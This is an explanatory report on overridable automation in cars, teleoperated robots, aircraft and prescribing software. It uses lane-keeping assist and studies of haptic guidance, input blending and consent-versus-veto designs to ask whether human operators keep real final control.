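# Do overridable suggestions keep the human operator in control?

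## What is an overridable suggestion, and what does final control mean?

An overridable suggestion is an action that a machine proposes or begins to carry out, but that the person in charge is free to reject. It may be a force on a steering wheel or joystick, a message on a screen, or a default that takes effect unless someone objects. Cars, aircraft, hospitals, remote-controlled robots and military systems all use such suggestions. In their literature review, *Haptic shared control*, Abbink, Mulder and Boer (2011) observe that designers of automation are commonly advised to leave final authority with the human. It is less clear whether the freedom to refuse is enough to give a person that authority in practice.

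Lane-keeping assistance, which most new cars now have, is one example. Cameras and other sensors track the car's position in its lane, and when the car drifts towards a marking, a motor turns the steering wheel back towards the lane centre. Suppose a driver on a British country road comes up behind a cyclist. She moves out towards the centre line to leave room and doesn't indicate, since the road is otherwise empty. The system detects that the car is leaving its lane and turns the wheel gently to the left, towards the cyclist.

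A motoring journalist testing a hatchback describes almost exactly this experience in BikeRadar's *Is lane-keeping car safety tech a danger to cyclists?* A columnist reports the same thing in The Daily Telegraph's *Why are lanekeeping safety systems always switched on?* These two anecdotes show that it happens, but not how often.

The driver is the operator, the person who works with the machine and is answerable for the outcome. The movement of the wheel is the suggestion, and the motor delivers it as a guidance force, a push towards the position the software has computed. The driver overrides the suggestion when she holds the wheel where she wants it, or turns it back, so that her choice prevails. Overriding is usually easy in this case. A former police driving instructor told BikeRadar that a firm tug on the wheel always overcomes the system, and an automotive software engineer said that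 manufacturers calibrate it to startle the driver and then give way. Flicking the indicator cancels the intervention altogether.

### Sharing control and trading it

The standard distinction between sharing and trading control comes from Sheridan and Verplank's *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (1978), which considered how a person and a computer might divide the job of running a remote-controlled machine. They share control if they are "working on the same task at the same time" and trade it if they work on the same task at different times.

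A driver shares control when she steers while the lane-keeping motor pushes on the same wheel. With adaptive cruise control, which holds a set distance to the car in front, she trades control, because the software manages the speed until she brakes or the system hands the job back. De Winter, Petermeijer and Abbink (2022) point out in *Shared control versus traded control in driving* that both can happen in one car at once, since the distinction applies to each control input separately. They also note that control can be traded without the operator's agreement. Advanced emergency braking can activate by itself in a critical moment and override the driver, whereas usually the driver overrides the system.

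Researchers have not used the term "shared control" consistently. Sheridan later described it as supervising some variables while controlling others directly. Endsley and Kaber, who study levels of automation, used it for systems in which the human and computer both generate options, the human picks one, and the two carry it out together. De Winter and colleagues complain that even specialists now apply it to any imperfect automation that still needs a person, much of which is really traded control.

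Abbink, Carlson and colleagues (2018) proposed a stricter definition of shared control in *A topology of shared control systems*. Human and robot must interact "congruently in a perception-action cycle", the loop in which an agent senses a situation, acts on it and senses the result. The task must also be one that either could perform alone under ideal circumstances. This second requirement excludes the stabilising computers in certain military aircraft. Pilots cannot refuse the computer's contribution and keep flying, because these aircraft are too unstable to fly without it.

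### One steering wheel, or two inputs blended by software

Within shared control there are two quite different designs. In haptic shared control ("haptic" refers to the sense of touch), human and automation both push on the same wheel, stick or pedal, and the position of that control remains the direct input to the machine. The two parties negotiate by force. Griffiths and Gillespie, whose steering system Abbink and colleagues discuss in the 2011 review, pictured a virtual spring between the steering wheel and a "home" angle that moves with the recommended direction of travel. In its simplest form the guidance torque is

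T = K(θₐ − θ)

where θ is the actual angle of the wheel, θₐ is the angle that the automation has computed, and K is the stiffness of the spring. The stiffness sets the level of haptic authority, or how firmly the guidance holds the control to the computed position; a stiff spring gives more support and is harder to overpower.

The other design has several names, among them input mixing and blending. Here the driver's steering command and the automation's command go separately into software, which combines them:

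δ = (1 − α)θ_d + αθₐ

The car receives δ. The driver's angle is θ_d, and the software gives the automation a weight α between zero and one.

Suppose the driver turns the wheel 4 degrees right to pass the cyclist while the software computes 2 degrees left, and ignore the gearing between the steering wheel and the tyres. Under haptic shared control, she feels a pull proportional to the 6 degrees of disagreement, but the car steers 4 degrees right as long as she holds the wheel there. Under blending with equal weights, the car steers only 1 degree right. She would have to turn the wheel 10 degrees right to get the 4 she wanted, and if α rose to one, turning the wheel would have no effect.

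Abbink and colleagues conclude in the 2018 paper that input mixing inherently gives the machine final steering authority. "Inherently" is perhaps too strong, since a driver can compensate for a modest, fixed weight, as the arithmetic shows. But to do so deliberately, she would need to know the weight and the automation's command, and blending hides the automation's activity unless the designer adds feedback. The 2011 review describes a similar problem in a flight system where a centred stick let the computer's inputs through to the aircraft. It notes that pilots would find it hard to understand when and how to disagree, because they could not tell what the automation was contributing.

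Blending can still be a good design for some tasks. Researchers in heart surgery have investigated robotic instruments that follow the heartbeat automatically, so that the surgeon can operate as though the heart were still. The surgeon has little reason to contest that correction. A hidden contribution becomes a problem when the operator might have good reason to disagree with it, as the driver behind the cyclist does.

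### Do warnings and advice belong here?

Auto Express' *What is lane-keeping assist?* distinguishes lane departure warning, which alerts the driver with a light, sound or vibration, from lane-keeping assistance, which steers the car. Under the strict definition of shared control, warnings do not count. Abbink and colleagues exclude simple warnings and decision support (software that helps a person choose) because these systems support perception but do not act to close the control loop. De Winter and colleagues also exclude them, because such a system makes a one-sided suggestion and the human alone then decides and acts.

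This boundary is sensible for an engineer tuning the interaction between a hand and a motor, but it matters much less for studying refusal. A nurse who reads a recommended dose on a screen and a driver who feels a tug on the wheel are both formally free to do something else, and either may go along with a wrong suggestion. The nurse does so by acting on the advice, whereas the driver may only have to relax her grip. This difference in what going along involves is a reason to study the two together, and it suggests a way to arrange suggestions on a single scale.

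The best-known scale of this type has ten levels. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) set it out in *A Model for Types and Levels of Human Interaction with Automation*, developing earlier work by Sheridan and Verplank. At level 1 the computer offers no help. From level 2 to level 4, it narrows what it offers from a full set of options to a single suggestion. At level 5 it carries out its suggestion if the human approves, and at level 6 it allows a limited time for a veto before it acts. At level 7 it acts and then informs the human, and by level 10 it acts without regard to the human. The paper also separates four functions that a designer can automate to different degrees: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. For example, a car might automate nearly all the sensing and leave all the steering to the driver.

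Five steps are enough to describe overridable suggestions. They condense the middle of the ten-level scale, add plain information at one end, and at the other end cover whether the operator can still undo what the machine has done.

| Form of suggestion | In the lane-keeping case | If the driver does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Information | A light shows that the car is near the line | The car stays on her course |
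| Recommendation | A message advises her to steer left | The car stays on her course |
| Action only with consent | The car offers to return to the lane centre if she presses a button | The car stays on her course |
| Action unless vetoed | The car announces a move to the left and allows her a moment to cancel it | The car moves left |
| Action that can be reversed | The car has moved left, and she can steer back | The car remains further left |

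The important change comes at the fourth row, where doing nothing starts to count as accepting the suggestion rather than refusing it. From there on, an operator who is distracted or unsure has in effect agreed. In the last row, the operator's control also depends on what can be undone outside the machine. A driver can steer back from the lane centre, but she cannot undo a collision with a cyclist on the way there.

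A guidance force does not fit into any one row. It resembles an action unless vetoed, except that the veto is continuous, so the driver can give way a little or a lot. Its position also depends on its strength. Abbink and colleagues explain in the 2011 review that, for the same steering error, the added force can range from zero, which leaves control fully manual, to a force so large that it is equivalent to full automation. Calling a system "overridable" therefore gives little information about what an override would require.

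### Formal authority and final control

An operator has formal authority when the rules or the machine's design give her choice priority. The Convention on Road Traffic, for example, requires every driver to have the vehicle under control in all circumstances. Final control is the operator's actual ability to notice a wrong suggestion, judge it wrong, and override it with another action in time. A person can have either one without the other. For example, a driver may have full authority over a car but be too late to redirect it, while a bystander may be able to grab the wheel without having any right to touch it.

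Not everyone accepts that the human should always have the final say. Inagaki and Sheridan (2012), in *Authority and responsibility in human–machine systems*, call the correctness of that principle "context dependent" and argue that a machine should sometimes take over authority on its own initiative. Emergency braking is one example. Their argument is about who should have the final say, which is separate from the largely empirical question of whether an operator who is supposed to have it can actually exercise it.

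In their 2011 review of haptic systems, Abbink and colleagues wrote that the operator "will always remain in control" if designers keep the added forces below the maximum that a human can generate. This is true in that the driver can overpower the motor, but it does not cover a driver who fails to realise that the motor is opposing them. The 2018 paper adds a requirement that, in a conflict, the machine should ensure that the human has both the "time and ability" to influence what it does.

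The word "ability" implies four conditions for a working override. This report uses them to organize the evidence, but no standards body has set them as a test.

The operator must first notice that something is wrong. A force on the wheel is easier to notice because the driver feels it as it acts. But BikeRadar points out that lane-keeping assistance is on by default, and that some owners may not know they have it until it intervenes. Problems are harder to notice when the system fails to act. For example, adaptive cruise control can suddenly lose track of the car ahead in a sharp bend. If no warning follows, this is a silent failure, which the driver can detect only by watching the road.

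She must then judge the suggestion correctly. This is easy when a cyclist is in plain view, but the same tug on the wheel can be right in other situations. Volvo has a system that nudges the car away from a cyclist when the gap looks too small, and a company engineer told BikeRadar that a second nudge follows if the car is about to cross the lane marking, because the neighbouring lane may be occupied. A driver who feels the wheel pull back towards the cyclist therefore has to decide whether the software has missed the bicycle or she has missed an oncoming car. Researchers use the term automation bias for deferring to a machine without adequate checking. It can lead to a commission error, which is acting on a wrong suggestion, or an omission error, which is failing to act because no prompt came. Operators can also make the opposite mistake of rejecting every suggestion without judging it.

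The third condition is that the operator's action can physically prevail over the suggestion. In a haptic system, this depends on how strong the guidance is and how strong she is. In a blended system, it depends on how the software weights her input against its own. An on-screen message doesn't physically resist her, but she still needs a working control to do something else. If the system will act by default, she needs a cancel button that she can find and has permission to use.

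Finally, the operator needs enough time to do all of this. Abbink and colleagues give the example of a wheelchair steered by brain signals, where the system has to communicate a chosen manoeuvre early enough for the user to overrule it. On the road, the time available depends on the gap the driver leaves. If the car moves sideways towards a cyclist at half a metre per second, it closes a 1.5-metre gap in three seconds and a half-metre gap in one. The journalist in BikeRadar reaches roughly the same conclusion. He thinks a considerate driver has the time and space to override the system easily, but he worries about the one who leaves too little room, is not ready for the intervention or reacts too slowly.

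Each condition depends on the ones before it, so strength in one does not make up for the absence of another. If, for illustration, an operator met each of the four conditions nine times in ten, given that she had met those before it, she would correct the machine in only about 66 of every 100 cases (0.9⁴ ≈ 0.66). Time is also limited, so a driver who takes longer to notice a problem has less time left to judge and to steer. Debates about military systems use a broader phrase, "meaningful human control", which also covers responsibility, but even there a person who cannot meet all the conditions can do little more than object.

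## How strong should a force on the controls be?

A stiff guidance spring is harder to override than a soft one, but a designer can't just choose the weakest force, because the driver might not notice a faint push on the wheel and would get very little help from it.

### From a sensor reading to a push on the wheel

Haptic guidance works in a loop. Sensors measure the state of the machine and its surroundings, such as the car's position and heading in its lane. Software then works out where the control should be. One lane-keeping system that Abbink and colleagues describe in their 2011 review does this by estimating how far the car will be, 0.7 seconds later (about 10 metres ahead at 50 km/h), from a line that cuts the bend slightly, as human drivers do.

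Next, the software turns the gap between the preferred and actual positions into a force, usually with the spring law given earlier, and a motor applies it. The driver can relax and let the wheel move, tense her arms to hold it still, or push along with the motor. The wheel settles where the torques balance, and its angle steers the car. The sensors then measure the result and the loop starts again.

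The preferred angle and the force are separate choices. The force matters because the software will sometimes get the angle wrong, and the stiffness then determines how much that mistake affects the driver. If the software always found the right angle, it could steer the car by itself.

### Pulling towards a path or pushing away from a boundary

A guidance force can pull the operator towards one preferred path, or push her away from places she shouldn't go. Rosenberg proposed the boundary version in 1993 and called the boundaries virtual fixtures. His first fixtures were simulated flat surfaces too rigid for the operator to push through. He also considered softer surfaces and fields that attract or repel. According to Abbink and colleagues, he found that one type of surface improved operators' performance by up to 70%.

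A boundary force acts only near the edges of the permitted space, whereas path guidance opposes every departure from the path, including harmless ones. The driver passing a cyclist would feel a lane-centring force as soon as she began to move out, but would feel a boundary force only near the lane marking. The boundary force gives her more freedom to disagree, but it also leaves her less room to correct her course if she is drifting by mistake.

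Some systems combine the two. Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Context-Aware Adaptive Shared Control for Magnetically-Driven Bimanual Dexterous Micromanipulation*, built a system for steering a four-millimetre magnetic robot through a model of branching blood vessels. The operator's two hand controllers pull towards a planned path with a force proportional to the deviation from it. They also push away from the vessel walls with a force

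F = k(1/d − 1/d₀)/d²

where d is the distance to the nearest wall, d₀ is the distance at which the force begins and k sets its overall strength. This force grows very steeply. If it begins 4 mm from the wall, for illustration, then moving from 2 mm away to 1 mm away multiplies it by twelve.

The right strength also depends on the type of control. Abbink's group at Delft University of Technology built an accelerator pedal that becomes stiffer as the car ahead gets closer. The pedal can push only against the driver's foot, so even extreme stiffness would just stop the driver from accelerating, not make the car drive itself. A steering wheel can push both ways, so a stiff enough spring around the preferred angle would steer the car automatically.

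### A model with two springs

A simple model shows what stiffness does to the wheel. It treats the driver's arms as a second spring, which pulls the wheel towards the angle she is aiming for. The wheel comes to rest when the two torques balance:

K_d(θ_d − θ) = Kₐ(θ − θₐ)

Rearranging gives the wheel angle:

θ = (K_d θ_d + Kₐ θₐ) / (K_d + Kₐ)

Here θ_d is the driver's intended angle and K_d is the stiffness of her arms, while θₐ and Kₐ are the automation's target angle and stiffness.

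Suppose the driver aims for 20 degrees to the right, the software's target is 0 degrees, and her arms have a stiffness of 10 newton-metres per radian (N·m/rad). The table compares a soft and a stiff guidance spring. The numbers are illustrative and leave out the tyre forces that turn a real steering wheel back towards the centre. They show where the wheel settles but not how quickly.

| | Soft guidance, Kₐ = 2 N·m/rad | Stiff guidance, Kₐ = 20 N·m/rad |
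|---|---|---|
| Wheel angle if she steers as usual | 16.7° | 6.7° |
| Torque she needs to hold exactly 20° | 0.7 N·m | 7.0 N·m |
| Wheel movement caused by a 1 N·m disturbance | 4.8° | 1.9° |

On a steering wheel 38 cm across, 7.0 N·m is about 37 newtons at the rim, roughly the weight of four kilograms. Most drivers can manage that, and regulators limit the force an override may require. Both springs are therefore overridable, but if the driver steers no harder than usual, the soft spring reduces the intended steering by a sixth and the stiff one reduces it by two thirds.

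The formula for the wheel angle has the same form as the one for blending two inputs in software. The automation's weight is Kₐ/(K_d + Kₐ), which is one sixth for the soft spring and two thirds for the stiff one. Unlike in software blending, the driver can change this weight herself by tensing her arms. If she raises their stiffness from 10 to 40 N·m/rad, the wheel angle with the stiff spring goes from 6.7 to 13.3 degrees.

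The last row of the table shows why anyone would want a stiff spring. Smisek, Mugge and colleagues (2017), in *Haptic guidance on demand*, derived an expression for the error that remains when an operator and a guidance spring follow a track together. In the notation used here, and leaving out a term for the arm's own resistance to moving along the track, it is

e = (f + Kₐ r) / (K_d + Kₐ)

where f is an outside disturbance, such as a gust of wind, and r is the error in the automation's target. Raising Kₐ reduces the effect of the gust. It also brings the operator closer to the wrong target, and with a very stiff spring she ends up with nearly the whole of the automation's error.

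So when the gust and the wrong target push the same way, more stiffness helps only if f is greater than K_d r. For a driver with an arm stiffness of 10 N·m/rad and software whose target is off by 5 degrees, the threshold is about 0.9 N·m. The driver is better off with stiffer guidance if the disturbances are larger than that, and with softer guidance if they are smaller.

### What a stronger force gains and costs

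Griffiths and Gillespie (2005), in *Sharing Control Between Human and Automation Using Haptic Interface*, tested this trade-off with the spring-guided steering wheel described earlier. Abbink and colleagues report that the guidance improved lane following by at least 30% and reduced the demand on drivers' vision by about 29%. Drivers who can feel the lane through the wheel don't need to look at the road as much to stay in their lane.

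Griffiths and Gillespie then placed obstacles in the middle of the path that the guidance was following. Drivers worked harder and hit more obstacles than they did with no guidance. The researchers had kept the stiffness low so that drivers could still override the guidance and change lanes, but this did not prevent the extra collisions. The same system that steered drivers towards the obstacles also encouraged them to look at the road less.

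A later laboratory steering task at Delft had similar results. Stiffer guidance generally improved performance and reduced effort, but it increased workload when the person and the automation disagreed. *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* (2026) found that drivers who experienced more conflict between their steering torque and the car's had a weaker sense that the car understood them, and recommended that designers keep interventions effortless and smooth.

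Sarabia, Marcano and colleagues (2024) note in *Lateral Evasive Maneuver with Shared Control Algorithm* that lane-keeping studies have mostly used torques of 2 to 4 N·m, and that one study put the best average value at 2.5 N·m. Researchers working on emergencies have tried 5, 8 and nearly 10 N·m.

Their own experiment put 24 drivers in a simulator at 90 km/h on a two-way road. A motorcycle suddenly pulled out from behind an oncoming car into the driver's lane, and a motor turned the steering wheel to help the driver avoid it. The motor's maximum torque was 3, 6 or 12 N·m. Drivers either watched the road or kept one hand on the wheel while solving a picture puzzle on a screen. The researchers counted an escape as safe if the car missed the motorcycle by at least 20 cm and stayed on the road. They also ran the system without a driver.

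| Maximum torque | Safe escapes, attentive driver | Safe escapes, distracted driver | Automation with no driver |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 N·m | 46% | 1% | Near miss every time |
| 6 N·m | About 63% | 30% | Safe every time |
| 12 N·m | 72% | 51% | Safe every time |

The last column shows that an attentive driver improved on the automation alone with the weakest motor, but adding a driver made the outcome worse with the two stronger motors. One possible reason, based on the two-spring model, is that a hand on the wheel resists the motor even when the driver has no particular plan.

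These results favour 12 N·m, or no driver at all, but the experiment only tested cases where the motorcycle was real and the correction was in the right direction. Sarabia and colleagues describe 12 N·m as strong enough to override the driver. If the motor had responded with that force to a motorcycle that wasn't there, it would have sent the car towards the edge of the road, and the driver might not have been able to stop it. Measuring the harm from such errors needs a different test. The drivers preferred 6 N·m and found 12 N·m too strong.

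*Cyber Racing Coach* (2025) describes an extreme case, a system that teaches people to drive a racing car with an assistance level from 0 to 100. At 0 the automation applies no torque, and at 100 the motor adds a counter-torque that should ideally cancel whatever the learner does. The learner can then no longer override the guidance, even with her hands on the wheel, though this may be reasonable for a demonstration lap.

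Designers have often set the strength by trial and error. Abbink and colleagues found that none of the user studies with a fixed stiffness explained how the researchers had chosen the forces. In his 2017 dissertation, *Systematic Framework for Teleoperation with Haptic Shared Control*, Smisek instead measured how far operators' arms give way to a force and scaled the guidance to suit a relaxed arm. Operators of a simulated remote-controlled aircraft liked this guidance, which reduced their physical and mental workload while keeping performance satisfactory. The approach makes sense if operators usually go along with guidance by relaxing, but it doesn't show how strong the force should be when they have a good reason to resist.

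### When the guidance has the wrong target

Most early studies gave the guidance perfect knowledge of the task. In *Robustness of Haptic Shared Control Against Model Inaccuracies During Telemanipulation*, van Oosterhout (2012) objected that full automation would be better if the software really knew everything, so he tested guidance with deliberate errors.

Fourteen people used a force-feedback arm to control a simulated robot, pushing a welding tool into a tube 30 mm wide with 0.1 mm of clearance and then turning the tool. A guidance spring pulled the tool along a path that was either correct or too high or too low by 7.5 mm or 17.5 mm. At the stiffness van Oosterhout used around the tube, the spring pulled a correctly placed tool away with about 2 newtons for the smaller error and 5 newtons for the larger one. The only camera pointed straight down, so participants could not see the error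 and had to feel it.

| Guidance | Average time to finish | Compared with no guidance |
|---|---|---|
| None | 15.8 s | |
| Correct | 10.9 s | Faster |
| 7.5 mm too high | 11.8 s | Faster |
| 7.5 mm too low | 13.8 s | No significant difference |
| 17.5 mm too high | 14.2 s | No significant difference |
| 17.5 mm too low | 19.6 s | Slower |

These times are for the arm at its best setting for transmitting contact forces. Van Oosterhout averaged over the two directions of error and concluded that guidance with small errors still helps, while guidance with large errors is at best no better than no guidance. The averages support this, but an operator on a particular job gets an error in one direction. When the path was 17.5 mm too low, the guidance made the whole task 24% slower.

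Almost all of the delay came from sliding the tool into the tube, which suggests that a target error that hardly matters in open space can become serious in a tight fit. This stage took 5.1 seconds without guidance and 10.2 seconds with the path 17.5 mm too low, while moving the tool through open space took about the same time however wrong the path was. The robot held the tool below its centre line, and van Oosterhout thinks this made the tool jam when the guidance pulled it downward. A separate upward force, which supported the weight of the operator's arm, may also have affected the comparison between high and low paths.

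Van Oosterhout repeated the test with the arm transmitting contact forces less faithfully and found a broadly similar pattern, which suggests that feeling the tube push back more accurately does little to help operators cope. Smisek later analysed how the guidance force and the natural contact force combine, and concluded that their interaction can mask the guidance's inaccuracy from the operator. When the object is also pushing back, the operator may not be able to tell which force comes from the object and which from a mistake in the software.

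### Letting the strength change

The best stiffness depends on whether the machine's target is right, so any fixed value will sometimes be wrong. Researchers have tried several ways of varying the stiffness during the task. The table shows who gains authority under each method when the software reports a danger that isn't there, and when it wrongly infers what the operator is trying to do.

| How the guidance changes | False alarm | Misread intention |
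|---|---|---|
| Stiffens as danger appears to rise | Machine gains | Machine gains if the manoeuvre looks dangerous |
| Softens around the angle that leads into an obstacle | Driver can choose left or right, but has to work to go straight on | Driver gains |
| Loses weight when the two steering inputs oppose each other | Driver gains if she steers against it | Driver gains if she steers against it |
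| Weakens as grip or muscle activity rises | Operator gains by gripping harder | Operator gains by gripping harder |
| Strengthens as grip rises | Machine gains if the operator grips harder | Machine gains if the operator grips harder |
| Changes mode after a sustained firm input | Operator gains by keeping up the pressure | Operator gains by keeping up the pressure |

#### Danger

The Delft group's lane-keeping system stiffened the wheel as the car got closer to the edge of its lane. Drivers kept to their lanes better and steered less, but some still fought the guidance sometimes. This rule works badly for the driver passing the cyclist, because the further she moves out to leave room, the more dangerous the software rates her position and the harder the wheel pulls her back. If the software fails to detect a real danger, the guidance stays soft, so she keeps her authority but gets no extra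 help. Smisek and colleagues object to this type of design, in which the system determines who is in control and the operator cannot directly change the level of support.

Software can change the target instead of the stiffness. Tsoi, Mulder and Abbink (2010) built a lane-keeping system that switches its preferred path to the next lane when the driver pushes firmly enough and the surroundings allow it. This feels like pushing the car over a small hill, and using the indicator makes the hill less steep. *Buzz Buzz* (2026) reports that drivers needed more torque at the start of a lane change but felt comfortable and in control. This removes the conflict as long as the software interprets the push correctly. If it mistook the driver's move around the cyclist for a lane change, it would begin to guide her into the oncoming lane. To prevent this, it would also have to detect the direction of traffic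 in that lane.

#### Softening the wheel so that the driver chooses

Della Penna and colleagues (2010) considered the case where an obstacle appears straight ahead and the software can detect it but can't determine which side the driver would prefer to pass on. Their system reduces the wheel's stiffness around the angle that leads into the obstacle. In very urgent cases the stiffness becomes negative, so the motor pushes the wheel away from that angle, toward whichever side the wheel is already on.

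Suppose, in the two-spring model, that the obstacle lies at 0 degrees, the driver's arm stiffness is 10 N·m/rad and the motor's stiffness is −5. If she aims 2 degrees to the left, the motor doubles the angle and the wheel goes 4 degrees to the left, but she has still chosen the direction. If the motor's stiffness is −10, the two stiffnesses cancel out, and the wheel has no resting position unless she tenses her arms.

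Abbink and colleagues report that in a driving simulator, this reduced crashes, effort and steering activity compared with unassisted driving. Drivers also responded at least 100 milliseconds sooner, which the researchers took as a sign that the drivers' muscles were reacting directly to the force.

If the obstacle turns out to be a shadow, the driver has to stiffen her arms to keep going straight, and a small unintended movement could become a swerve. She has more control over which way to turn than over whether to turn at all.

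#### Disagreement between the two inputs

*Composite Nonlinear Trajectory Tracking Control of Co-Driving Vehicles* (2025) describes a system that blends the driver's steering with the automation's and changes their weights according to how well they agree. The software multiplies the two inputs and adds up the result over a period. When the inputs are in the same direction, the total is positive and the automation's weight rises to relieve the driver. When they are in opposite directions, the total is negative and the driver becomes dominant.

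This suits the driver behind the cyclist, who steers right while the software steers left. But the total doesn't show who is correct, so a driver who panics and swerves the wrong way gains authority too. Authority can also shift too late. If a driver has agreed with the automation for most of the period, the total is still positive when she starts to disagree, so the automation's weight is high when she first needs to override it. A shorter period would help, but it might also make the weights change too readily.

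#### Grip and muscle activity

People tend to tighten their grip when they want to resist a force, so several groups have used grip as a signal. But people also tighten their grip when the task becomes difficult and they could benefit from more help. Smisek and colleagues tested both interpretations with eight employees of the European Space Agency.

Participants turned a handle to keep a dot on a winding track while a guidance spring helped them. In one group of trials the spring became stiffer as they squeezed the handle, and in another it became softer. The stiffness ranged from 0.5 to 5 N·m/rad, and a light grip did not change it. The researchers sometimes pushed the handle off course, as a gust of wind would, and sometimes shifted the guidance to a wrong track.

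When the guidance followed the wrong track, letting participants soften it by squeezing worked well. Average stiffness fell by about 2 N·m/rad, and participants needed 4.8 newtons less steering force than against a fixed spring at the strong setting. Under the opposite rule, squeezing to resist a wrong suggestion made the suggestion stronger, and participants had to use more force than under the softening rule. But when a gust hit, participants tensed up to hold the dot in place, and the softening rule took away help they could have used.

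With the wrong track, participants strayed further under both grip rules than with a fixed weak spring, which could do little to mislead them. They knew which kind of disturbance to expect and had practised for a minute with each, whereas a driver on a real road wouldn't know in advance whether she would meet a gust or a software error. Of the two rules, the softening one better preserves the operator's final control, because if it misreads the grip, the operator loses some help but can still steer.

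Wang, Suga and colleagues (2021), in *Effect of Fixed and sEMG-Based Adaptive Shared Steering Control*, applied the softening rule in a car simulator. An armband measured electrical activity in the driver's forearm muscles. The guidance ran at full strength when the muscles were at rest and fell steadily to zero as the driver approached maximum grip. Eighteen drivers changed lanes and then returned at 50 km/h, sometimes while adding numbers they heard every three seconds. They used less steering torque with the adaptive guidance than with a fixed version or none, and it also reduced their risk of leaving the lane.

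It is hard to say how much of this came from adapting. The fixed guidance ran at 25% of full strength, and the adaptive guidance was stronger than that unless the driver squeezed with more than 75% of maximum effort, so the adaptive version was probably just stronger for most of the drive. It also guided drivers through a manoeuvre they had been told to perform, so they had no wrong suggestion to resist.

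Distracted drivers tended to loosen their grip and follow the fixed guidance. Under the adaptive rule, a looser grip gives the machine more authority, whether the driver relaxes because she trusts the system, is tired or has stopped paying attention. This may be welcome if the guidance is right, but the driver may not have meant to hand over control.

#### Loose reins, tight reins and learned authority

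Goodrich and colleagues (2008) used two explicit modes in a flight simulator, modelled on riding a horse. A rider on a loose rein lets the horse find its way and feels what it is doing. In loose-rein mode, the automation holds the stick stiffly around its target position. In tight-rein mode, the stick is less stiff and the pilot has most of the authority. If the pilot keeps up a firm input in loose-rein mode, the system switches to tight-rein mode.

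The pilot needs no separate switch, because pushing back both overrides the automation and requests more control. Returning to loose rein, where the automation has more control, is more doubtful, because the automation may either offer the change or begin it itself. It could therefore take control back from a pilot who had taken over because of a persistent fault. When Abbink and colleagues reviewed the idea, including a version for cars, researchers had published few experiments testing it.

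In *Human–Centered Cooperative Control Coupling Autonomous and Haptic Shared Control* (Sato and Wada, 2025), the operator of a simulated underwater robot decides where the automation may act alone. She squeezes a small gripper attached to the joystick to set the size of a circle around the position she wants. Inside the circle, the automation steers and the joystick has no effect. Squeezing tightly shrinks the circle until she has full manual control.

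Four operators tried the design in a pilot experiment. On a stretch that required precision, they deviated from the path by an average of 0.08 metres, compared with 0.16 under ordinary haptic guidance. On a stretch where they had to intervene to avoid a moving obstacle, the average was 0.40 metres, compared with 0.15. Sato and Wada think the operators moved the joystick by accident as they squeezed the gripper. Four people are too few to settle the matter, but the same problem could plausibly arise in any design where operators ask for control with the hand they use to steer.

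The magnetic robot system by Wang, Lu and colleagues uses a neural network to set how much weight the automation has for each hand, based on video of the robot, the operator's grip force and the distance to the vessel wall. Eight participants had up to 76.6% fewer collisions with it than with fixed weights or abrupt switching, and reported up to 44.4% less workload.

The designers capped the automation's weight at 0.9 so that the operator always keeps at least a tenth of the control. At that limit, if the automation is holding the robot's magnet still, she would have to command a 10 mm movement to move it 1 mm. In a narrow vessel, she might need that movement at once. The system also weakens the pull she feels towards the planned path as the automation's weight increases. And because a trained network sets the weight, she can't use a simple rule, like "grip harder to take over", to predict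 how the system will respond.

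## How insistent should a message or recommendation be?

Designers can set the strength of a guidance force with one number, the stiffness of the spring. A message or a default has no equivalent number, but designers can still make it easier or harder to refuse.

Suppose a doctor prescribes the blood thinner warfarin to a patient who is taking an antibiotic that raises the risk of bleeding. The prescribing software could word its warning as "possible interaction" or as "do not prescribe". It could give a probability or state the danger as a certainty. The warning could appear while the doctor is still choosing a drug or after she has filled in the order. If she doesn't respond, the software could hold the order or send it. To go ahead anyway, she might have to click once, type a reason or telephone a pharmacist.

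Wording, stated confidence and timing mostly affect whether the operator notices the warning and how she judges it. The rule about silence determines what happens if she neither notices nor judges it. The effort of refusing is most like stiffness, because it determines how sure she has to be before she refuses.

### Asking for consent or allowing a veto

Aviation researchers distinguish "management by consent", in which automation acts only if the pilot agrees, from "management by exception", in which it acts unless the pilot vetoes the action. Wesley Olson and Nadine Sarter surveyed 206 airline pilots and found a strong preference for management by consent. The pilots' main reason was control. The preference shifted towards management by exception when time was short, workload was high or the task was less critical.

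Consent gives a pilot control only if she understands what she is agreeing to. *Management by consent in human-machine systems* (Olson and Sarter, 2001) tested this with 30 Boeing 757 pilots. Each flew eight simulated descents while responding to clearances, air traffic control's instructions on height, speed and route. Every descent contained a different conflict that should have led the pilot to refuse or intervene.

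The conflicts were of two types defined earlier in Olson and Sarter's *Informed consent in distributed cognitive systems* (1999). In a goal conflict, the clearance itself is wrong, as when the pilot is instructed to descend to an altitude above the aircraft. In an implementation conflict, the clearance is fine, but the automation carries it out in a way the pilot doesn't expect or want.

Pilots often missed the conflicts, especially under time pressure, and so allowed the automation to go ahead. They did particularly badly with implementation conflicts, and worst when the automation did more than they expected. Olson (2001), in *Identifying and Mitigating the Risks of Cockpit Automation*, gives an example. In some flight computers, entering a new landing runway also deletes the altitude restrictions stored for the descent, since a new runway often means approaching from the opposite direction.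 But if the change is only to a parallel runway, air traffic control still expects the pilot to obey those restrictions. A pilot who checks that the computer has the new runway will find what she expected and have no particular reason to look for a deletion.

Convenience can make operators less likely to catch a bad instruction. Olson describes a simulator study in which software loaded clearances straight into the flight computer. Pilots using it were less likely to notice an instruction to "descend" to an altitude above them. They were also less aware of their current altitude, so when the aircraft unexpectedly climbed, they intervened late or started troubleshooting an autopilot that they wrongly thought was faulty. Entering the altitude by hand is tedious, but it may give the pilot a reason to compare it with the altimeter.

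Making pilots distrust the automation probably won't solve the problem. In his dissertation, *Supporting Coordination in Widely Distributed Cognitive Systems*, Olson (1999) found that high trust in air traffic control contributed to poor detection of conflicts, but so did low trust in the automation. Olson and Sarter blame the missed conflicts on poor feedback and on pilots' difficulty in predicting what the automation would do next, and adding an approval button fixes neither.

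These experiments show that consent can fail, but they did not compare it with a veto. A pilot who overlooks a conflict gets the same result under both designs, but if the pilot is too busy to look at all, a consent design does nothing and a veto design acts. Consent is therefore safer when waiting is safe, but it may be more dangerous when the aircraft needs to do something soon.

An operator with a veto must also decide when to use it. In *To Intervene or not to Intervene*, Dekker and Woods studied proposals to let aircraft choose more of their own flight paths while air traffic controllers managed only the exceptions. A controller in that position may have to choose between stepping in early with little evidence that anything is wrong and waiting for better evidence until too little time is left.

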